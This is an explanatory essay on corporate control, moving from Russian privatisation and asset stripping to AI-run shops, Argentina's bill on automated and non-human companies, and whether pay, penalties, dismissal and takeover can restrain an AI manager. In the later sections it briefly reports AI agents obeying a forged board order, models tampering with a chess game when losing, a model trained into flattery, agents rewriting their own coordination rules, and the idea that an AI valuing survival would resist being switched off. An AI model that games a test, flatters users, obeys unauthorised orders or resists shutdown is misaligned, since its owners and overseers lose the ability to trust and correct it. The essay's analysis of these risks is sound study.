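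Gazprom executives transferred assets worth millions of dollars to companies that their families owned. Much more went to Itera, a gas trader registered in Florida, which became Russia's second-largest gas company with the help of fields that had belonged to Gazprom. Itera denied any wrongdoing. Its head, Igor Makarov, said that Gazprom had always made good profits, of up to 60 per cent, on their business together (Zawya 2003).

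Hermitage Capital, an investment fund run by William Browder, started buying Gazprom shares in 1998 and bought many more in the autumn of 2000. Browder wrote in his memoir, *Red Notice*, that he had calculated from public records that the managers had given away just under a tenth of Gazprom's gas reserves. The shares were priced as if the managers had taken nearly all of them. Publicity about how much they had taken could therefore raise the price even before anyone stopped the theft.

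In December 2000 investors called for an independent audit by Deloitte and Touche. Gazprom's managers agreed only to a confidential review by the company's existing auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had approved the accounts during the years in question. According to the Carnegie Endowment, someone leaked the report after the board received it in June 2001, and Browder drew five examples of misconduct from it, although the auditor had found nothing improper. Hermitage sued PricewaterhouseCoopers the next year, without success.

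By then Vyakhirev had gone. Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor as president, had ordered his removal at the end of May 2001. The state directly controlled only five of the eleven seats on the board, as Jamestown Foundation's *Change at Gazprom* (2001) notes, but the directors' vote was unanimous. The minority shareholders had supplied evidence and caused embarrassment, and one of their allies, the former finance minister Boris Fyodorov, sat on the board. But they could not have removed Vyakhirev without the president, who needed only to use votes the state had owned all along.

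The new chief executive, Alexei Miller, had worked with Putin in St Petersburg. Euromoney's *Gazprom goes under the knife* considered loyalty to Putin his main qualification. He removed some of the executives closest to Itera, and Gazprom began to press Itera for its assets back. In one of the first deals, Gazprom regained a majority stake in Purgaz, which held a large gas field, and left Itera with 49 per cent. Fyodorov called this "one small Christmas gift", according to RFE/RL.

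Gazprom recovered more over the next two years, and its share price rose many times over, which benefited small shareholders as well as the state. But in 2003 an even more obscure intermediary, Eural Trans Gas, took over Itera's profitable business of carrying gas from Turkmenistan to Ukraine. Eural Trans Gas had been registered in a Hungarian village a few weeks before it got the contract. Gazprom also gave up control of its insurance company, Sogaz, to a bank whose main shareholder was a friend of Putin's. In November 2005 Russia refused to let Browder back into the country.

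### Yukos after its reform

Khodorkovsky changed course around 2000. Yukos published accounts to American standards, appointed independent directors, paid large dividends and, in 2002, disclosed who owned it. Self-interest could explain the change. Yukos had by then bought out most of its subsidiaries' minority shareholders on terms it largely dictated, and Menatep's owners held about 60 per cent of the whole group. Each dollar they diverted from Yukos would now cost them 60 cents in profits and much more in the value of their shares, because share prices depend on expected future profits. By 2003 Yukos was worth more than $30 billion.

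This was roughly what the reformers of 1992 had predicted, though it had come at the expense of minority shareholders. Yukos's owners now had valuable property and needed courts that could protect it from the government.

Police arrested Khodorkovsky in October 2003. He had been financing opposition parties and discussing the sale of a large stake to ExxonMobil. The tax authorities then billed Yukos for more than $20 billion in taxes, interest and penalties. The company had sold its oil through shell firms in regions with low taxes, a version of the scheme it had once used against its shareholders. Other oil companies had done much the same, including Sibneft, but the state treated Sibneft's owner, Roman Abramovich, very differently. In 2005 Gazprom paid him and his partners about $13 billion for a company that had sold for about $100 million in the loans-for-shares auctions.

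In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production subsidiary to collect the tax. The only bidder was an unknown company founded about two weeks earlier, which paid $9.35 billion. The state oil company Rosneft bought the bidder within days. Rosneft's chairman, Igor Sechin, was also deputy head of Putin's staff. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft acquired most of what was left. The Russian state's tax claims ruined Yukos, unlike the Dutch East India Company, which was already ruined when the Dutch state took it over.

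The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had imposed some penalties on Yukos unlawfully and had collected the debt far too quickly, but it did not find proof of a political motive. In 2014 it awarded Yukos's shareholders €1.87 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

In July 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague went further, finding that Russia had set out to bankrupt Yukos and transfer its assets to state companies. It awarded three shareholders more than $50 billion, after reducing the sum by a quarter because Yukos had abused the tax rules. A Dutch court annulled the awards in 2016, an appeal court restored them in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. By then interest had raised the debt to more than $65 billion. Russia has not paid, so the shareholders are trying to seize its property in other countries.

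Two of the three winners belong to Khodorkovsky's former partners in Menatep, and the third is a pension fund for Yukos employees. The winners do not include the people who lost their investments to Menatep in the 1990s.

The state's recovery of control brought the public some benefit. Oil companies paid more tax after 2003, as oil prices were rising, and the money helped to pay pensions and the national debt. But the government could have collected more tax without giving Yukos's assets to Rosneft. It punished asset stripping selectively, and officials close to the president gained control of companies that neither voters nor other shareholders could easily question. Asset stripping at Gazprom was less open under Miller than under Vyakhirev, but the government used the company to put pressure on neighbouring countries, which its other owners may not have wanted.

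### Czech investment funds and Poland's slower route

The Czechs also used vouchers but gave insiders much less. Citizens paid about $35 to take part, and most handed their vouchers to investment funds, which could each hold up to 20 per cent of a company. In theory, this solved the problem of scattered shareholders.

It left open who would supervise the funds. A fund's managers typically earned a yearly fee of 2 per cent of its assets. If they raised the value of a company by $1 million, a fund with a fifth of the shares gained $200,000, and the managers' fee rose by $4,000 a year. They could keep much of any $1 million they helped to move out of the company. Czechs called this "tunnelling", and the word spread to other languages. Banks ran many of the largest funds and lent to the same companies, so they had reason to keep bad borrowers in business. The state still held large stakes in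 those banks.

Poland opened its economy to competition and cut subsidies in 1990 but did not start mass privatisation until 1995, and the programme covered only about a tenth of industry. Many state enterprises began to reorganise before they were privatised, as Boycko and colleagues acknowledged at the time. Poland also had a strict securities regulator from 1991. Edward Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Andrei Shleifer later credited this regulator with much of the Polish stock market's better performance compared with the Czech Republic's.

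Hoff and Stiglitz collected figures that allow a rough comparison:

| Country | Economic output in 2000, as a share of 1989 | Firms that did not trust the law to protect their property and contracts, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 127% | 25% |
| Czech Republic | 98% | 55% |
| Russia | 63% | 73% |

Poland had other advantages, including many new private businesses and the prospect of joining the European Union. The Czechs also had the prospect of joining, so the gap in trust between the two countries fits the view that the way they privatised mattered.

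### Wrong order or least bad choice?

Kraakman and colleagues had supported rapid privatisation, but concluded that it leads to massive self-dealing unless a country already has institutions to control it, and that Russia made this worse by selling its largest companies cheaply to dishonest buyers. Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, also blame the allocation of shares to insiders, but add that Soviet planners had drawn the boundaries of many firms in ways that made no commercial sense. If no owner could run a factory at a profit, its manager gains more by breaking it up and selling the parts than by keeping it open.

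Hoff and Stiglitz explain why the new owners did not demand better law. In their model, everyone who controls a company either builds it up or strips its assets. People who build support the rule of law, while those who strip assets oppose it, so the rule of law is less likely to be established as more people strip assets.

In their numerical example, building a company earns 1 if the rule of law arrives and ¼ if it doesn't. Stripping earns each owner between 0 and 1, depending on their skill at it. If a fraction *x* of owners strip, the chance of getting the rule of law is (1 − *x*)². When nobody strips, the rule of law is certain and building is the best choice for everyone. But if 1 per cent strip, the chance falls to 98 per cent and building earns 0.985 on average, so the 1.5 per cent of owners who are best at stripping would now rather strip. That lowers the chance again, and the process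 continues until two-thirds of owners are stripping and the chance of the rule of law is one in nine. Everyone, including the strippers, would have done better under the rule of law.

The good outcome can be stable with different numbers, so the model shows only that private ownership does not necessarily create a demand for law. Hoff and Stiglitz also point out that Russian owners could send their money abroad, where the courts protected it. More than $15 billion a year left Russia between 1995 and 2001.

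Shleifer and Treisman (2003), in *A Normal Country*, reply that critics expected too much. They argue that by the late 1990s Russia had become a typical middle-income democracy, with the corruption and weak protection for investors that such countries usually have. Leeson and Trumbull, in *Comparing Apples*, think other formerly socialist countries make a better comparison than Mexico or Argentina. Even then, the result depends on which countries are chosen, since Russia looks bad beside Poland but its output fell about as much as Kazakhstan's or Kyrgyzstan's.

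The reformers' best argument is that keeping companies in state ownership would not have stopped managers from stripping them. Managers already controlled the enterprises and had powerful allies in parliament. Gazprom's managers, for example, stripped it even though the state remained its largest shareholder throughout. Kraakman and colleagues accept that self-dealing would have continued without privatisation, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

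This is a better defence of the 1992 concessions than of the 1995 auctions. By 1995 the government was choosing buyers for some of its best remaining companies, and it did not have to let banks that wanted to buy them run the sales. Uneximbank handled the auction for a controlling stake in the metals company Norilsk Nickel and won it with a bid of $170.1 million, $100,000 above the minimum. A rival had offered $355 million, but the organisers rejected its bid, saying it could not guarantee the money.

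## Companies run by AI agents: first trials and Argentina's bill

In the first trials of AI-run firms, the agents lost money mostly by giving it away. Unlike the Russian managers who stripped their companies, an AI agent that runs a shop has no private firm to receive the money.

### Claude's shop

In the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, supplied a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers on the office chat system. It emailed Andon Labs when it needed physical work done, and the start-up's staff stocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without Claude's knowledge.

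By Anthropic's account, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Employees persuaded Claude to give them discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It said it would end discounts after someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for one, but it was offering them again within days.

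Anthropic tried again with newer models, better records of costs, and a second agent as chief executive. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The chief executive helped less because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

The *Wall Street Journal* put a similar shop in its newsroom in late 2025 and lost more than $1,000. One journalist forged board minutes suspending the chief executive agent's authority. Both agents accepted the forgery, and the shop gave its goods away. The agents could not reliably tell who was entitled to give them orders, so an outsider took over with one false document, whereas Air Products failed to get past the Airgas board after trying for more than a year.

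The owners could have ended either trial at any time. They could read the agents' messages, and a person had to stock the shelves.

Andon Labs had already tested agents in a simulated vending business, where each started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. In one run, an earlier Claude model wrongly concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the fee, and the model tried to report the charges to the FBI as theft.

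In 2026 Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Luna picked the stock and hired people to work there. Andon Labs signed the lease and was the workers' legal employer, so it could overrule Luna or close the shop. If it had closed the shop, it would still have owed the rent.

### Three businesses run by Steve-001

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco start-up, bought existing businesses for its agents to run. Two of its founders sold an earlier AI laboratory to Microsoft in 2017. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that the company first tested AI agents on a theme-park simulator, where human players did several times better than the leading models. In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and try to double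 that business's revenue within six months.

By November Skyfall's system, Steve-001, was running three small digital businesses. Monthly revenue at one had grown by 127.7 per cent since Skyfall bought it. At another it was still 3 per cent lower than at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. These figures come from Skyfall. They do not show whether the owner is better off, because a business can raise revenue by advertising heavily or selling below cost.

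Steve-001 is a network of agents with different jobs. During a routine website update, the agent responsible for growth gave the work to the engineering agent, which sent it straight back. They kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access it needed to make the change. Steve-001 eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now decides what to do when agents disagree.

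The new rule seems sensible and could help many human firms. But in an ordinary company, the board or the shareholders decide whether to change such rules, while Skyfall's agents now make some of these changes themselves. The human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. How much control the owner keeps depends on which decisions count as important, and on whether the agents can change which ones do.

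Skyfall owns the businesses and the software, so it can switch the agents off. It also evidently keeps records detailed enough to trace a task from one agent to another. An owner who only rents the software might see much less.

### The law looks for a human

None of these agents owned the business it ran. In the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (2026), the lawyer Pablo Serdán points out that agents that sign contracts and move money always do so inside a company with human owners. The law treats the AI as that company's tool.

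A passenger brought a claim against Air Canada after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages. Such claims are harder when several companies built and operated the system. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025 because governments could not agree, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

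Company law usually requires human managers too. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be human, and a British company needs at least one human director. American law is much looser about limited liability companies (LLCs), which need no board and can adopt almost any management arrangement in their operating agreements.

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern explained how someone could use this freedom to make a company without members. The founder forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's output. The founder, who is the only member, then resigns. This leaves the program in control of a legal person, although no law has recognised the program itself. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a few months, but Bayern argued that under some statutes the operating agreement can override this. He also suggested forming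 two LLCs, each the other's only member.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that legislators clearly assumed an LLC would have members, and that courts would reject Bayern's reading of the statutes. Scherer is probably right about how judges would rule, but a company that pays its bills and its annual fee may never give anyone a reason to take it to court.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took up that danger in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that firms with no human controller would do best in crime, where having nobody to arrest is the greatest advantage. American states often don't know who controls the companies they charter, so they could not tell which ones had no humans behind them. Governments also compete to charter companies, which would weaken any one government's attempt to ban such firms.

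*How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes making AI agents easier to hold responsible through "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which the agents would run and humans would own. Someone harmed by an agent first needs to know which agent did it, but agents can copy themselves, split up or disappear. Under the proposal, the victim could sue the A-corp behind the agent's action and trace it to a human owner.

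Arbel and his co-authors also expect the agents in charge of an A-corp to protect its money, and therefore to share control only with agents that have the same goals. But Claude looked after the money rather badly in Anthropic's shop. The first part of the proposal does not depend on this expectation and looks more useful. An A-corp is much closer to an ordinary company than to Bayern's, because it has owners.

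### Milei's article and the text of the bill

Argentina may be the first country to draft a company law with firms run by AI agents in mind. On 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to replace the general companies law of 1972. A few days later President Javier Milei promoted the plan in a *Financial Times* article to which his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, contributed. According to *Compact*, the article was titled "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself" and included the slogan "Let Buenos Aires be for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail."

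The article promised a "non-human corporation" operated by AI agents or robots, along with low corporate taxes and no regulation of AI. Milei called limited liability a precondition for such firms. He cited a case against bZx, a lending service run by a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. A DAO's members hold digital tokens, and its rules are a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers share. Hackers had stolen money from bZx's customers, and in 2023 a federal court in California found that the law could treat the DAO as an ordinary partnership, which would make its members personally liable.

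The bill goes less far than the article:

| | Milei's article | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Human shareholders are optional | One or more "persons" must contribute and share the losses |
| Workers | AI agents or robots | A company may do without employees if it puts "Automated" in its name |
| Management | AI agents | A DAO needs human administrators |
| Liability | Limited | Limited, but founders and administrators can be personally liable |

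The rule about owners comes from Article 1 of the government's published draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026). A "person" there can be another company, so an automated company does not need a human as its direct owner. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, says the bill would also let one single-member company own another. A long chain of such companies could make the humans at the top hard to find, though Milei promised that firms would have to disclose them.

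According to Marval, an automated company does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents without needing employees. It would not be a new type of company, and having no employees would not remove the need for directors. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) cites legal commentary finding that a director who sets up or supervises an AI system remains answerable for what it does.

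The bill creates a new type of company for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) in Articles 258 to 265. Its administrators must be human, and the public register must record their appointment and departure. The promoter, who signs the founding document, is personally liable for obligations from before registration but is released once the company is registered. After that, the company must pay from its own assets for any damage its program causes. Administrators are liable if they act with intent to harm, abuse their powers, or break the law, the company's rules or their instructions. It is less clear whether they are liable for simply failing to watch the program. Where money-laundering rules apply, the company must also appoint a human compliance officer.

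Officials could demand information about how the technology works, but would need a court order for parts of the program that are trade secrets. The bill adds special grounds for dissolving a DAO: its main program can never run again, its members have permanently lost access to it through no fault of their own, or someone has changed it so that it no longer identifies them. Dissolution might settle who owns what, but a program on a blockchain can keep running after a judge has closed the company. The company's human administrators could stop the program only if they had kept the technical means.

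### The Dutch East India Company again

Milei compared his plan with the founding in 1602 of the Dutch East India Company, which he credited with inventing limited liability, though the company's legal form emerged piecemeal. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June, objecting to the comparison for a different reason. Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood* reproduces his article in translation.

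Harari argued that legal personhood would let a company with no humans in it own property, hire people, sue its critics and give money to politicians. He cited tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, in which advanced AI models that were losing at chess tampered with the game. He thought AI-run companies would be just as quick to find gaps in the law. A human chief executive also has a life outside the company and fears prison, while an AI would have only the company and might do anything to avoid bankruptcy.

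Harari wrote that the Dutch company's invention mattered most to the people it conquered in Jayakarta. He warned that countries granting personhood to AI risked creating AI states, in which companies without people would rule over humans and be even harder to rebel against than company-states.

Milei replied in full on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, their victims have more need of a company with assets they can claim. He added that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the American energy trader Enron collapsed in a fraud. He also expected AI to lower the cost of starting a business and so produce many small firms rather than a few dominant ones.

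His point about victims holds only if the company has enough assets. Suppose a venture has a 90 per cent chance of earning $50,000 and a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 million of damage. On average it loses $55,000, so nobody should start it. But an owner who puts it in a company with $10,000 of capital can lose only that sum, and gains $44,000 on average. If the damage occurs, victims recover 1 per cent of their losses. Any company can be used this way, as critics of limited liability have long said, but the problem becomes more serious if AI makes it cheap to set up and run thousands of them.

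Milei also thought Harari had contradicted himself by saying that an AI doesn't fear punishment but would go to any lengths to avoid bankruptcy. If it does fear bankruptcy, Milei argued, it should be more careful than a human. But fear of bankruptcy and fear of punishment have different effects. A manager who fears bankruptcy will be cautious while the company is healthy but may gamble once it is failing. For example, a firm with debts of $1 million and assets of $900,000 will go bankrupt if it does nothing. A bet with equal chances of leaving it with $1.2 million or $200,000 loses $200,000 on average, but gives it a 50% chance of survival. Human managers make such bets too, although fear of prison keeps some of them from committing fraud. This doesn't show whether any penalty would restrain an AI manager.

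Milei replied that the Dutch company had sovereign powers because the state had delegated them, so "it was the State that caused and allowed the abuse." He is largely right about the Dutch charter. But the English company conquered Bengal without a plan from London, and its payments to the Treasury then made the state slow to take control. Argentina could come to depend on AI-run firms in the same way. El Cronista reports that Sturzenegger predicts AI agents will account for 90 per cent of economic output in ten years and hopes Argentina will profit by hosting them.

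The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, joined the debate the next day. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) objected that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks it would not take itself, and let the entity fail when things went wrong. He also doubted that fines or the threat of being switched off affect an AI the way fines or prison affect a person. He added that AI systems can be copied by the million, which would make the principle of one person, one vote meaningless and let them flood public debate.

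Brakel distinguishes the "thin" personhood that companies have from the "thick" kind that includes political rights. His argument about voting concerns the thick kind, which Argentina's bill does not offer. The bill gives thin personhood only to companies, not to AIs, but it lets a company use AI for nearly all its work. His first objection applies fully to such a company, because that objection depends only on limited liability.

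### The Senate hearings and a rival bill

The Senate's committee on general legislation held its first hearing on 24 June. Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the agency that oversees companies in Buenos Aires, said the bill would not change civil or criminal liability (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*). *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the objections concerned liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs.

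The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the committee heard twelve speakers. Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento* records opposing views. Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, accepted that the old law needed changing but said this bill would only free business owners from responsibility. Matías Álvarez, the head of the government's financial intelligence unit, said it would strengthen controls on money laundering. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, warned that founders would keep leaving for places with more modern law, such as Delaware.

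Much of the opposition at a third hearing, which La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported on 19 August, was unrelated to AI. Officials from La Pampa and La Rioja complained that the bill interfered with the provinces' right to run their own company registers. The senate of Corrientes province has also asked its national senators to defend that right. The dispute matters for control of AI-run firms because the bill would forbid registries and regulators from issuing rules that restrict what it allows. If officials noticed a new kind of abuse, they might have to wait for Congress to change the law.

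The committee's chair, Nadia Márquez, called one more hearing for the following week to finish taking evidence. As of that report, the bill was still in committee. After committee, it would need the approval of the full Senate and the Chamber of Deputies.

A rival bill in the Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also recognise automated companies and give them limited liability. But each company would need a named person living in Argentina to answer for the system's lawful operation and for the company's duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the administrators, and any members who had tolerated the vacancy, would be personally liable for debts that arose during the vacancy. Filling the post would restore limited liability only for later debts.

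Larger or riskier automated companies would have to insure against harm to others, so that victims could be compensated even if the company had too little money to pay. All automated companies would have to keep records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions. If a company voluntarily registered its most critical AI systems, the responsible person would be presumed to have taken proper care.

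This design is better than the government's, mainly because of the insurance and the records. Its weak point is that Article 21 makes the responsible person answer for the AI system without giving them the power to switch it off, so a company could hire someone poor and powerless to take the blame.

### American states that bar AI personhood

Some American states have already ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government and courts from recognising AI as a legal person. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

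These laws would stop an AI from owning a shop in its own name, but they would not stop a company from letting an AI run one. Bayern's method also does not require the law to treat the program as a person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to closing this gap, because it would also prohibit AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers.

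## Which means of control depend on managers being human

A ban on AI managers, like the one in the Ohio bill, would be easy to evade. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* that a company could keep a human frontman to sign the paperwork while AIs made all the decisions.

Owners would then have to control the AI with the same six means they use on people. They could still vote the AI out, sell the company or ask the state to close the company. Human managers seldom face any of these measures, but they behave well partly because they know they could, and partly because they want to keep their income, reputation and freedom. How well each means works on an AI depends largely on how much of its effect on people comes from these motives.

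### Pay and the wish for money

The founder in Jensen and Meckling's model bought a luxurious office because other shareholders bore most of the cost. An AI manager has no use for such an office, but it may also have no use for share options. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that performance pay relies on a manager's self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. Developers could perhaps give the AI a desire for wealth, but it would then have a reason to take the owners' money, which is the problem performance pay is meant to solve.

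Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. Claude's losses in Anthropic's shop are an example, and a bonus would not have prevented them.

The closest equivalent to pay is the reward used in training, when developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This reward has the same weakness as a badly designed bonus. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of ChatGPT from April 2025 that had learned to please its users, and so flattered them and encouraged dangerous ideas. A shareholder can't correct such a reward, because the developer sets it before the company rents the model.

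Pay is a much weaker means of controlling an AI manager than a human one, though it may still work on the AI's supplier, which does want money. An owner could tie the supplier's fee to the company's results. If the supplier charges for computing time instead, it earns more when the AI manager works inefficiently, much as the Dutch East India Company's directors once earned more when a fleet cost more.

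### Prison and a $10 million temptation

Suppose a company can gain $10 million by breaking the law, with a 20 per cent chance of being caught. A court can take at most the $30 million the company has. The expected penalty is 20 per cent of $30 million, or $6 million, so a manager who considers only the company's money will break the law.

A human manager might also go to prison and never work in business again. If this manager would pay $30 million to avoid that, the expected loss is 20 per cent of $60 million, or $12 million, so breaking the law no longer pays.

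In general, if an illegal act gains *G* and the chance of detection is *p*, the possible loss must exceed *G*/*p* to deter it. Here that threshold is $50 million. Raising the fine above $30 million adds no deterrence, because that is all the company can pay. The manager's fear of prison more than makes up the missing $20 million. If the manager were an AI that did not fear prison, lawmakers would have to make up the difference in some other way.

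They could make the company hold more capital. If it had $60 million to lose, its expected penalty would be $12 million, the same as the human manager's. But honest companies would also have to raise the extra $30 million. If investors want a return of 8 per cent, that costs $2.4 million a year, which would keep many small firms out of business. Better detection might be cheaper. If detailed records of the AI's decisions raised the chance of detection to 40 per cent, the original $30 million would be enough.

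Compulsory insurance would also cost honest companies less, but it deters lawbreaking only if companies likely to break the law pay higher premiums. Suppose an insurer promises to pay victims up to $60 million and charges every company the same premium. Victims are better off, but the company has no more reason to obey the law. If the insurer tests the AI and finds that it would commit the act, the insurer should add the expected payout of $12 million to the premium. The act would then cost the company more than it brings in. Insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so the law would have to make them pay victims anyway.

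In 1991, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more drastic option, which is to make the shareholders of any company pay accident victims what the company cannot, each in proportion to their holdings. Someone with a tenth of the shares would owe $3 million of a $30 million shortfall. This works only if the victims can find the shareholders.

### What the AI has to care about

More capital deters an AI only if its aims lead it to protect the company's money. Arbel and colleagues expect that its aims usually will, because almost any long-term goal requires resources, especially computing power. But if the owner has told the AI to maximise this year's sales, a penalty imposed after a three-year court case will come too late to affect that goal.

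The penalty also has to fall on the right AI. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one will not deter either. An AI that runs ten companies for the same purpose might similarly accept the loss of one.

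The owners do care about their $60 million, so a capital requirement gives them a reason to choose a careful AI and check its work, whatever the AI's aims are. If the owners can tell a careful AI from a careless one, this is a better justification for the rule than hoping the AI itself will worry about losing the money.

Although an AI model has no career to ruin, a scandal can damage its supplier's reputation. Kolt cites an argument that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to public criticism. A supplier could lose thousands of customers over one scandal, which might be a stronger incentive than any single executive faces. This incentive would work only for failures that people can trace to the model rather than to how one company used it.

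### Duties of loyalty and care

Many laws punish people only for what they knew or intended. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* warns that such rules work less well for AI, because it can cause harm that nobody intended. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* describes a proposal by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge their conduct by objective standards.

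Company law also relies on fiduciary duties, which require managers to be loyal to the company and careful with its property. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) notes that such duties let people trust agents they can't fully supervise. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee, 2026) argues that an AI incapable of fulfilling these duties should not manage a firm. Rhee wants owners to write the duties into a contract, approve certain decisions themselves and keep the power to remove the AI. Owners would also have a strong reason to monitor the AI, because they could be liable to people it harmed.

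A human director who breaks these duties may have to pay damages, but an AI with no money of its own cannot. The owner can therefore use the contract mainly to decide what to test for, and must rely mostly on approval and removal for control. An "artificial fiduciary" might fit more easily as an independent director alongside human ones, a role that Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes. The human directors would still be personally liable.

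In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects loyalty and care to matter less as machines take over more decisions. The remaining human manager would be more like a trustee, who protects property and makes few business decisions. Fagan accepts that no company has reached this point yet. For example, a rule to buy materials at the lowest price is easy to automate, but it may lead a company to a supplier whose workers are about to strike.

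### Dismissal, takeover and the withdrawal of money

Dismissal is a much stronger remedy for bad management when the manager is an AI. Replacing a human chief executive can take months and a large severance payment, whereas an owner could replace an AI manager in an afternoon, pay no severance and keep all its records.

The threat of dismissal is probably weaker against an AI than against a human. The English East India Company's merchants had profitable private trade to lose if the company dismissed them, and an AI may have nothing comparable. An AI that valued its own survival would have more to fear, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt warns that switching off an agent that a company relies on for important work could also be very costly.

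None of this helps scattered shareholders to act together. The owners of the Pennsylvania Railroad would have had to collect the same proxies to vote out an AI as to vote out its human managers. If human directors choose the AI, they can also use it to protect their own positions, for instance by having it prepare the case against any challenger.

A takeover corrects bad management only if the buyer can run the company better. Shares that trade at $60 may be worth $100 under better managers. If the better manager is an AI model that anyone can rent, the board can get shareholders the extra $40 by changing supplier, without a takeover. Takeovers may therefore become rarer. They may not become any easier, though, because a board that refuses to change supplier can still use a poison pill against a bidder who would profit by replacing it.

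Withdrawing capital may be the means of control that weakens most when AI replaces human managers. A company with hundreds of employees soon needs money, while some AI-run firms will need very little. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that gathers articles from the web, sends them to subscribers, collects their payments and pays its bills. If it takes in $5,000 a month and spends $500 on computing, it can continue indefinitely without investors, even if no one remembers who owns it.

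A large AI-run firm would need much more computing power, and its computing suppliers could stop the business at once by cutting off access. They would have a power over the company that shareholders gave up when its capital became permanent.

### Closing a firm that has nobody to arrest

When a government closes an ordinary company, it relies on managers to hand over the accounts, banks to freeze the money and employees to stop work. To close an AI-run firm, it has to reach the businesses that host the software and hold the firm's money. If those businesses are in its own country, the government may be able to close the firm in hours, with few employees to protest. If copies of the software run abroad, closing the local company may achieve little.

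Fagan is particularly concerned about AI systems whose owners have hidden their ownership to avoid tax. He proposes that the first person to gain access to such a system and take charge of it should become its owner, with a public bounty if the system is worth too little to justify the effort. The courts and tax authorities would then have someone to pursue. But the rule would also reward people for breaking into software and claiming it had no owner.

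Arbel and colleagues would enforce the law through things most firms cannot do without, such as access to American customers and computing power. This approach is more promising, and it resembles how American states regulated Standard Oil's sales when they could not control its charter. A state would still have strong power over firms that need something within its territory, but it could have very little over the rest.

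### Staff who could refuse

Besides the six means of control, owners and governments have relied on companies' need for employees, soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Someone leaked the auditor's report on Gazprom. A rebellion by the East India Company's own soldiers led to the end of its rule in India. OpenAI's staff got the chief executive's dismissal reversed by threatening to leave.

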